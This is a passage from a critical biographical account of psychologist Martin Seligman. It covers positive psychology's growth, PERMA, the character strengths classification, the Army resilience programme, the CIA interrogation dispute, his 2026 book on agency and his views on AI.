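Seligman then began organising the field. According to the Positive Psychology Center, his steering committee included Csikszentmihalyi, the well-being researcher Ed Diener, the former APA president Ray Fowler, the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the philosopher Robert Nozick, the psychiatrist George Vaillant, and Christopher Peterson, Seligman's collaborator on explanatory style. Peter Schulman, who had worked with Seligman on the insurance studies, managed the money and operations.

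They put much of their effort into recruiting younger researchers. An early six-day meeting produced a network of 18 early- and mid-career scientists. The John Templeton Foundation funded an annual prize for mid-career researchers, first awarded in February 2000. Seligman described it as the largest monetary award ever given in psychology.

*Positive Psychology Network Progress Report* (Seligman, 2005) describes the network's first five years. The network had supported 29 small research groups, which it called pods, across more than 50 universities. It had made 23 grants to young scholars, with money from Templeton and the Annenberg Foundation, and 26 grants of up to $2,000 to early-career researchers. The polling company Gallup supported an annual summit in Washington. A week-long summer institute near Milan in 2004 had 115 applicants for 19 places. More than 300,000 people had completed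 questionnaires on the network's public website.

These numbers show how quickly the field attracted people, but they are little guide to the quality of its findings, and some were counted loosely. Seligman counted 27 university programmes in positive psychology, but a place needed only two interested academics to qualify. The pods' research was varied. Tim Kasser surveyed 117 people about Christmas and found that those who had focused on family and religion were happier than those who had focused on spending and presents. Sonja Lyubomirsky, Diener and Laura King reviewed evidence on whether happiness leads to success as well as the reverse. Their evidence included experiments and studies that followed people over time, which can help answer that question in a way that a single survey such as Kasser's cannot.

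Relying on foundations also brought their interests into the field. A later Templeton grant paid for five projects, including one by Vaillant on the role of spirituality in successful lives. According to a summary of the Positive Psychology Center's work from around 2005, one aim of Vaillant's project was to make the importance of spirituality "acceptable to the skeptical academic mind". That is a strange aim for a study, since it assumes that spirituality is important, which is part of what the study might have tested.

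The Positive Psychology Center was officially created on 7 November 2003, according to its annual report (2026). With Seligman as director, it took over much of the research, training and publicity. Most accounts date its professional degree, the Master of Applied Positive Psychology, to 2005, though some give 2003. Fowler proposed an international association in 2006, according to the International Positive Psychology Association's *IPPA Fellows 2011*, and became an adviser to its executive committee.

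### Character strengths

In *Character Strengths and Virtues* (2004), an 800-page book, Peterson and Seligman tried to give researchers on good character a common manual. The field had nothing like the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which psychiatrists used to diagnose mental disorders. Seligman called the book an "Un-DSM". The Mayerson Foundation funded the work.

Peterson and Seligman looked for virtues that people had valued in many cultures and periods, from ancient China, India, Greece and Rome to the modern West. They settled on six: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. Because these virtues are very general, they listed more specific and measurable strengths under each. Temperance, for example, covers forgiveness, humility, prudence and self-regulation. Twenty-four strengths met the criteria of being widely endorsed across cultures and history,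 valued for their own sake as well as for their results, and conducive to thriving. Experts reviewed the research on each strength, and the project team wrote questionnaires that rank a person's strengths, with versions for adults and young people.

The team also tested whether the list was universal by asking English-speaking scholars from more than 50 nations whether each strength had a clear equivalent in their home culture's language, and whether people there celebrated it and deliberately taught it to children. The answers suggested that all 24 strengths were recognised around the world.

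This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The team had first identified the strengths in the United States, so the survey could show that other cultures recognise an American list, but it was not designed to find strengths the list had missed. Scholars who speak English are also likely to know Western ideas better than most of their compatriots do. Even if the six virtues recur throughout history, this does not show that the book groups the 24 strengths under them correctly.

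The classification gave researchers a shared vocabulary, and the team used it to compare age groups. Gratitude, humour and love were the most common strengths among children and adolescents, while prudence, forgiveness, spirituality and self-regulation were among the least common. Adults had a similar profile, though hope, teamwork and zest were relatively more common among the young. The questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, so these comparisons may partly reflect which qualities people like to claim.

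### From happiness to PERMA

Seligman also wanted a theory of what a good life contains. In *Authentic Happiness* (2002), he divided happiness into positive emotion, engagement and meaning. In *Flourish* (2011), he changed the subject of the theory from happiness to well-being and added two elements, relationships and accomplishment. The five elements are known by their initials, PERMA.

| Element | What it covers | In the 2002 theory? |
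|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Feeling good | Yes |
| Engagement | Absorption in an activity, as in flow | Yes |
| Relationships | Friends, family, intimacy and other social ties | No |
| Meaning | Belonging to and serving something larger than oneself | Yes |
| Accomplishment | Achievement pursued for its own sake | No |

Seligman made the change because of the tests that *Flourish* sets for an element. It must contribute to well-being, many people must pursue it for its own sake, and researchers must be able to define and measure it independently of the other elements. A runner might train for years to break a record without enjoying it, becoming absorbed in it or thinking that it serves any larger purpose. Under the 2002 theory, nothing she is working towards is part of a good life. Seligman thought that people do pursue achievement for its own sake, so the theory had to include it.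 He had long given achievement a central place, and had argued in *The Optimistic Child* that self-esteem comes from doing well and that adults should not try to build it directly.

These tests do not clearly limit the list to five elements. Health could also qualify, because it contributes to well-being, many people value it for its own sake, and doctors can measure it without asking about friendships or meaning. Autonomy is another candidate. In the 2000 special issue, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci described competence, belonging and autonomy as basic human needs. The first two resemble accomplishment and relationships, but PERMA has no equivalent of autonomy.

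The Center presents PERMA as a description of what people seek, not what they ought to seek, and accepts that people will draw on the five elements to different degrees. This makes the theory less prescriptive than a single recipe for happiness, but also harder to test, since a person can do well with very little of one element.

### The online trial of 2005

Seligman wanted exercises that large numbers of people could use cheaply, and he and his colleagues tested several over the internet. *Positive Psychology Progress* (Seligman, Steen, Park and Peterson, 2005) reported the trial and is the first entry on interventions in the Positive Psychology Center's *Selected Scholarly Articles*.

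The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the exercises or to a placebo exercise. In one of the real exercises, people wrote down three good things that had happened each day and why they thought each had happened. Asking why applied Seligman's older interest in explanations to good events, whereas *Learned Optimism* had concentrated on bad ones. According to the Center's summary from around 2005, several of the exercises made people happier and less depressed for more than three months, while the placebo had no lasting effect.

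Random assignment and a placebo make this much better evidence than the studies of insurance agents and Harvard graduates, because people who would have become happier anyway should have been spread evenly across the groups. But participants in such a trial report their own moods and can usually guess what a happiness exercise is meant to do. A placebo removes this problem only if people expect as much from it as from the real exercise. The researchers had devised the programme they were testing, so independent trials matter more than usual.

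The group then combined the most effective exercises in a workshop for students with mild to moderate symptoms of depression. The students improved substantially and remained better three months later. Symptoms in the control group rose, which accounted for part of the difference between the groups at three months.

Seligman's group used the same ideas to develop positive psychotherapy, a treatment for depression. They argued that existing treatments helped only about half of patients, partly because therapists concentrated on what was wrong. The success rate alone does not support this explanation, since a treatment can fail for many reasons. Their own therapists would also help patients build positive emotion, engagement and meaning, hoping to relieve symptoms and prevent relapse.

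### Humanistic psychology

Humanistic psychologists had a strong claim to have worked on positive psychology's subjects first. In the 1950s and 1960s, Abraham Maslow, Carl Rogers and others studied fulfilment, growth and what Maslow called peak experiences, in reaction to behaviourism and the clinical focus on illness. The textbook *Welcome to Positive Psychology* acknowledges a great debt to them and says that one of Maslow's statements of purpose could serve as positive psychology's own.

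In 2000, Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi acknowledged the humanists' vision but said that the humanists had not built up much evidence. They added that some versions of humanism had encouraged self-centredness, and pointed to bookshops with far more shelves on crystal healing and "reaching the inner child" than on serious psychology. According to the Center, Seligman does not claim that positive psychology is new. The Center credits him and his colleagues with uniting scattered research, raising money for it and insisting on scientific methods.

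The point about evidence has some merit, but Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi weakened it themselves. They praised Ryan and Deci's research on self-determination for showing that the promises of 1960s humanism could "generate a vital program of empirical research". That research was well under way by 1985, long before Seligman's presidency. The complaint about self-help is even weaker, because Seligman wrote popular books on happiness and his Center offered happiness coaching. He mainly added organisation and money, on a scale the humanists had never had.

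### PERMA and life satisfaction

Another objection is that PERMA adds little to existing measures. Diener and others had long studied subjective well-being, which means how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. In 2018 Goodman, Disabato, Kashdan and Kaufman found that scores on PERMA and subjective well-being were very highly correlated, so a researcher who already measures subjective well-being learns little by also measuring PERMA.

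Seligman answered the same year in *PERMA and the Building Blocks of Well-Being*. The Center likewise describes the five elements as building blocks that enable well-being. On this view, a high correlation is expected, because people who have more of what produces well-being should also be more satisfied with their lives. The elements could still be useful separately, because two people may give their lives the same score, one because she has few friends and the other because he finds his work pointless, and they would need different help.

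This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the evidence the theory needs. If PERMA lists the causes of well-being, researchers need to show that increasing each element increases well-being, and a correlation between questionnaires cannot show that. Accepting this defence also means giving up the idea that PERMA measures a different kind of well-being from the one Diener was already studying.

### Circumstances and culture

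Critics also object that positive psychologists ask people to change their outlook when their circumstances are the problem. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Martin Seligman and the Rise of Positive Psychology* sums up the field's advice as fighting pessimism, counting one's blessings and reframing one's view of reality, and calls it a philosophy suited to a Western world that Seligman believes is steadily improving. Someone with an insecure job or a violent neighbour may get little from such advice. In *Positive Psychologists on Positive Psychology*, Jarden quotes a related point from Csikszentmihalyi, that the real interventions in people's lives are families, schools, jobs and political systems, because they last a lifetime rather than two weeks.

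The founders reply that institutions were one of the field's three levels from the start. The special issue included an article by Barry Schwartz, who argued that too much freedom of choice can make people dissatisfied and depressed, and that most people in the world neither expect nor want that much. In 2004, Diener and Seligman proposed that governments regularly measure well-being alongside economic output, so that policy would consider it.

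In practice, the field worked less on institutions than on individuals. The main project of the network's Positive Institutions Center was a civics programme in 22 cities, in which school students questioned candidates for mayor and wrote to newspapers. Short-term evaluations found that the students became less cynical and more inclined to vote. These results were worthwhile, but the institutions around the students stayed much as they were. Seligman had once given circumstances more weight. The 1978 paper on helplessness listed changing them first among its treatments.

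## Large programmes, disputes and the work on agency, 2007 to 2026

### Schools and the US Army

In 2007 Seligman's group began teaching its courses to whole institutions. By May 2026, according to the Positive Psychology Center, the group had run more than 500 programmes for over 60,000 people, including teachers, doctors, police officers and a professional basketball team. Many took the courses in order to teach them to others.

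Geelong Grammar School in Australia was an early customer and built positive psychology into the life of the whole school. Bhutan's Ministry of Education adopted a "Gross National Happiness" curriculum for all its schools, developed and tested with the Positive Psychology Center. The Center says in its overview of Seligman's career that studies have shown its school programmes prevent depression and anxiety, but independent reviewers have judged the Penn Resiliency Program much less favourably.

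The largest programme was for the US Army. General George Casey, then the Army's Chief of Staff, wanted resilience training for his troops quickly, and Penn began providing it in 2009 as part of the Comprehensive Soldier Fitness scheme. Sergeants took a ten-day course where they practised questioning their own pessimistic thoughts, much as children did in the school course. They then taught the skills to their units. According to the Center, many thousands of trainers have taught more than a million soldiers. Most soldiers therefore learned from someone new to the material, although the Center had partly blamed uneven results in schools on differences in leaders' training.

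In 2011 the Army published its own evaluation, which compared brigades with and without these trainers. Soldiers in the brigades with trainers improved slightly more on a questionnaire about their own emotional and social fitness. The psychologists Roy Eidelson and Stephen Soldz objected that the evaluators had not measured post-traumatic stress or depression, and that other differences between the brigades might explain the result. The first objection is more serious, because soldiers who have just taken a resilience course know which answers on the questionnaire would make them seem resilient.

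Critics also objected to the $31 million contract, which Penn received without competing for it. Seligman (2018) wrote in *The Hoffman report, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the defense of the nation* that he believed the Army chose Penn this way because Casey was in a hurry and no other organisation had as much experience of training resilience trainers or had published as much research on the subject. Urgency is a normal reason to skip bidding. But much of the research was about schoolchildren, and the average effects were small, so it gave the Army little reason to expect results in soldiers facing combat.

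Some critics also alleged that the contract was a reward for helping the government with counter-terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No evidence for this has emerged, but Seligman did have contacts with the CIA.

### The interrogation dispute

The CIA's interrogation programme relied on two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. Both had worked at a SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) school, where the US military exposes its own personnel to harsh interrogation so that they can withstand it if captured. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, recount that in July 2002 Mitchell proposed using twelve techniques from this training on prisoners. The techniques included waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in a cramped space. The CIA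 approved ten techniques in August, and over the next three weeks the two men used such methods daily on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah.

In its 2014 report on the programme, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the two psychologists had developed theories of interrogation based on learned helplessness. David Hoffman, a lawyer, reached a similar conclusion. The APA's board had hired him in November 2014 to find out whether the Association had colluded with the government over harsh interrogation, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report*. Mitchell disagrees with both. He wrote in a 2016 email to Seligman that he "did not base [his] approach on learned helplessness".

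Hoffman's team identified four contacts between Seligman and this group. All of them involved Kirk Hubbard, who headed a research branch at the CIA.

| Date | Contact | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 December 2001 | Seligman hosts a meeting at his home on how to respond to terrorism. Hubbard and Mitchell attend. | A written summary lists both men. |
| April 2002 | Hubbard and at least one colleague visit Seligman and question him about learned helplessness. | Seligman and Hubbard both remember it, but disagree about who came. |
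| 3 April 2002 | Hubbard, Mitchell and Jessen visit. | Hubbard remembers it. Seligman does not, but accepts that it happened. |
| 17 May 2002 | Seligman lectures for three hours to about 100 people at a SERE conference in San Diego. | Everyone agrees on the lecture. Accounts differ on whether Mitchell was there. |

Seligman says he has never aided torture and never would. By his account, his visitors asked how research on learned helplessness could help captured Americans resist interrogation, and nobody mentioned prisoners held by the United States. The December meeting produced six policy recommendations, none of them about interrogation. He says his only CIA contract was in the early 1980s, to analyze world leaders' speeches for optimism and pessimism.

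Hubbard and Mitchell both told Hoffman's team that they had never discussed interrogation with Seligman. This gives his account some support, but both had their own reasons to say so, and the accounts are not fully independent. In 2012, when a reporter asked Seligman about his CIA contacts, he sent his answers to Hubbard to verify. He did the same in 2015 with his answers to Hoffman.

The visitors' interest in interrogating prisoners is well documented. In February 2002 Jessen, on behalf of the military agency that runs the SERE schools, invited Seligman to speak. That month, Jessen also sent the agency's commander a draft plan for "exploiting" detainees with SERE techniques. The visit of 3 April came six days after the capture of Abu Zubaydah. But these plans were secret and Seligman had no security clearance. The press report that Hoffman's team thought would have raised suspicion appeared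 in December 2002, seven months after the San Diego lecture.

What Seligman suspected can only be inferred, and Hoffman and colleagues were inconsistent about it. In the body of their report, they found it "difficult to believe" that he did not at least suspect an interest in interrogation. In their summary, they added that this depended on how likely such a use would have seemed in 2002, and that they had too little information to know what he thought. They found no evidence that he helped to design the programme. Seligman calls this exculpation, which is a little too strong, since the team stopped investigating the matter once it found no connection with APA officials. He also attributes the allegation about the Army contract to Hoffman, who had reported it as the critics' claim and included Seligman's denial.

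An email Hubbard wrote in March 2004 remains hard to explain. In it he said Seligman had "helped out a lot over the past four years", but the known contacts cover about five months. Hubbard told Hoffman's team that he basically meant the meetings at Seligman's home, while Seligman said Hubbard had told him it referred to the San Diego lecture. Hubbard may have worded it loosely, and no further contact has come to light.

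Marks (2018), who invited Seligman's reply and edits the journal that published it, called Hoffman's report "full of speculation, unsubstantiated evidence, and innuendo". This is a fair description of the remarks about what Seligman must have suspected, but not of the list of contacts, which Seligman accepts.

The philosopher Tamsin Shaw made a different criticism in *‘Learned Helplessness’ & Torture* (2016), an exchange with Seligman, arguing that an opponent of torture in his position should have asked the CIA some obvious questions. Seligman answered that he took his visitors at face value, and that suspecting them would have required hindsight and a conspiracy theory. He also speculated that his critics were anti-war activists who wanted to frighten psychologists away from working with the military. His critics' motives have no bearing on whether he should have asked. Given the secrecy,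 he was unlikely to get an honest answer, but asking would at least have put his objection on record.

Seligman also argues that learned helplessness would defeat the purpose of an interrogation. An interrogator offers better treatment in exchange for the truth, and a prisoner who has learned that nothing he does matters has no reason to accept. This is a good argument against making prisoners completely helpless, but an interrogator could use helplessness more selectively. Hoffman and colleagues quote an account by Gregg Bloche, who has written about the programme, in which interrogators first reduce a prisoner to despair and then reward true answers and punish false ones. This would teach the prisoner that only cooperation improves his treatment.

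Such a plan depends on spotting lies, and Mitchell asked at a 2003 conference organised by the APA and the CIA how to tell whether a terrorist was lying. The theory could therefore have influenced the programme without Seligman's knowledge, though that would not mean the methods worked. Marks quotes the foreword to the Senate report, which says the CIA had earlier concluded that coercion "will probably result in false answers".

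### *Agency* and the history of progress

Seligman told his side of the dispute in a memoir, *The Hope Circuit* (2018). Scientific American's *Review of The Hope Circuit* explains that the title alludes to the finding that control is what is learned. *Tomorrowmind* (2023), written with Gabriella Kellerman, is about how people can thrive in a changing workplace.

His latest book, *Agency: The Psychological History of Human Progress* (September 2026), extends his work on helplessness from individuals to civilisations. He defines agency as the belief that one can influence the world, and divides it into three parts. Efficacy is the expectation of achieving a particular goal now, and it makes people try hard. Optimism is how far into the future they expect to be able to achieve it, and it makes them persist. Imagination is the range of goals they think they can achieve, and it makes them innovate.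 Optimism and imagination resemble the stable and global dimensions of the 1978 theory, which also concerned how long a belief about control lasts and how widely it applies.

Seligman argues that societies progress when people have agency and stagnate when they do not. In the earliest writings, he says, gods command and humans obey. Humans gained more agency between about 1100 and 600 BCE, and by 400 BCE the Greeks had a great deal of it. Augustine's theology, in which only God truly has agency, then contributed to almost a thousand years of stagnation in the West. Progress began again around 1450, stopped when Reformers abandoned free will in 1525, and resumed in England in 1660. Agency spread widely with the Industrial Revolution and became almost universal around 1950.

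His evidence includes a study of words in ancient texts. He told Klein, for the Penn alumni magazine article *Don’t Only Connect—Get Situated and Practice Agency*, that he had first relied on selected quotations. He then gave AI models a list of words such as "choice" and "freedom" and had them examine texts in several languages. He reported that by 500 BCE the Hebrews, Chinese, Greeks and Persians had a rich vocabulary for human agency that their ancestors had lacked. In a March 2026 talk, summarised by the company FlexOS, he added India. He used Claude to generate hypotheses and ChatGPT to check them.

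Counting words is better than choosing quotations, because other researchers can repeat it. But some of the examples in the FlexOS summary are wrong. It lists the Hebrew words *bachar* (to choose) and *ratzon* (will) as later additions, absent from the Torah. Both are in Genesis, the first when Lot chooses the plain of the Jordan. It also contrasts the *Odyssey*, whose hero acts through *mētis* (cunning), with earlier Homeric Greek, but the *Iliad* already praises Odysseus for his *mētis*. These words might still have become more common over time, but that would be a weaker finding, and it could reflect the kinds of text that survive. The earliest Chinese writings are mostly records of divination, which concern what heaven wants, while later ones include philosophy. Specialists in each language would be a better check than a second chatbot, which isn't independent because it has probably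 learned from many of the same books as the first.

Even a real change in vocabulary would not show that agency caused progress. The literary agency InkWell Management claims in its description of the book *Agency* that innovation thrives in some eras and stalls in others, "often under identical material conditions". Seligman was more cautious with Klein, saying that material conditions and ways of thinking change each other. To separate them, he would need to show that agency rose first, using a measure of agency that does not depend on the progress itself. For the time before writing, his argument is circular, because he infers agency from the control of fire and the invention of agriculture, which are the achievements it is supposed to explain.

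The dates are also a problem for the thesis. The Center's summary lists Shakespeare among the achievements of the age that began in 1450, but he wrote all his plays after 1525, when progress had supposedly stopped. Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo also did most of their important work in that period. The Dutch Republic flourished then too, under a Calvinist church that denied free will in salvation. Europeans also invented spectacles and the mechanical clock during the supposedly stagnant Middle Ages.

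Klein also asked about the 20th century, which had abundant agency but also the Holocaust, Stalin's camps and two world wars. Seligman acknowledges this difficulty in the book, writing, "The imagination that built cathedrals built Auschwitz." He recommends wiser agency rather than less of it, with imagination disciplined by moral seriousness. He told Klein that he was not trying to explain "the awful stuff", only how one psychological trait drives progress.

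This answer changes the theory, though an author may choose to explain only part of history. If agency can produce either cathedrals or death camps, it explains how much people attempt, and something else explains whether the result is progress. That may be moral seriousness, which is not among the three components. This also weakens his forecast that an "Age of Agency" will become the first age of well-being, provided that humanity avoids disasters such as nuclear war, some of which highly agentic people could cause.

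### Views on artificial intelligence

In *Do Machines Do?* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, Seligman doubted that the machines of the time did anything voluntarily, though he admitted to knowing little about how they worked. He argued that human thinking consists largely of imagining possible futures and choosing among them, under pressure from competing goals and limited time and energy. He then described a machine that would imagine and evaluate possible futures, choose among competing goals, and take shortcuts because its resources were scarce. It would also compete, cooperate and try to persuade. He wrote that such a machine would justify a discussion of whether it had civil rights or feelings, and whether it was dangerous or a source of great hope.

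By 2026 he was enthusiastic about AI, telling Klein that he had "never had a colleague like this before". In the March talk he argued that AI is creative as one half of a pair, as Lennon and McCartney were together. He worried that children who leave decisions to AI will not learn to make their own. He also called abduction, the leap to the best explanation of the evidence, uniquely human "at the moment" and perhaps forever.

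He based this partly on what Claude had told him about itself. It described itself as a "coherence machine" with no contact with the real world, and estimated that it could have made seven of the twenty greatest scientific discoveries, or eighteen with the help of robots, but not Darwin's or Einstein's. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence and does not replace testing them. The examples also do not fit his conclusion. Claude's seven included plate tectonics, which it would infer from the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and that inference is a leap to the best explanation, or abduction. Matching Darwin or Einstein is a much higher standard than being able to use abduction, which doctors do whenever they infer a disease from its symptoms.

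### Present posts and honours

Seligman, now 84, still holds his chair at Penn and directs the Positive Psychology Center. He teaches the introductory course in its master's programme, and more than 145,000 people have enrolled in his online course on positive psychology. The University of Pennsylvania's *Martin Seligman* lists imagination, coaching and agency among his current research interests.

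The American Psychological Society honoured him for basic science in 1991 and for applied work in 1995. The APA gave him its award for distinguished scientific contribution in 2006 and its award for lifetime contributions to psychology in 2017. In 2025 the Society for Military Psychology, a division of the APA, gave him its John C. Flanagan Lifetime Achievement Award for research and service.

Klein quotes Seligman's biography as calling him "the most influential psychologist in the world". The Center's annual report attributes this to the website Academic Influence and lists its rankings of him as first for 2010–2020 and for 2025, and among the top ten for 1970–2020. Rankings of influence reflect how much attention a person's work receives and don't measure whether its claims are right.
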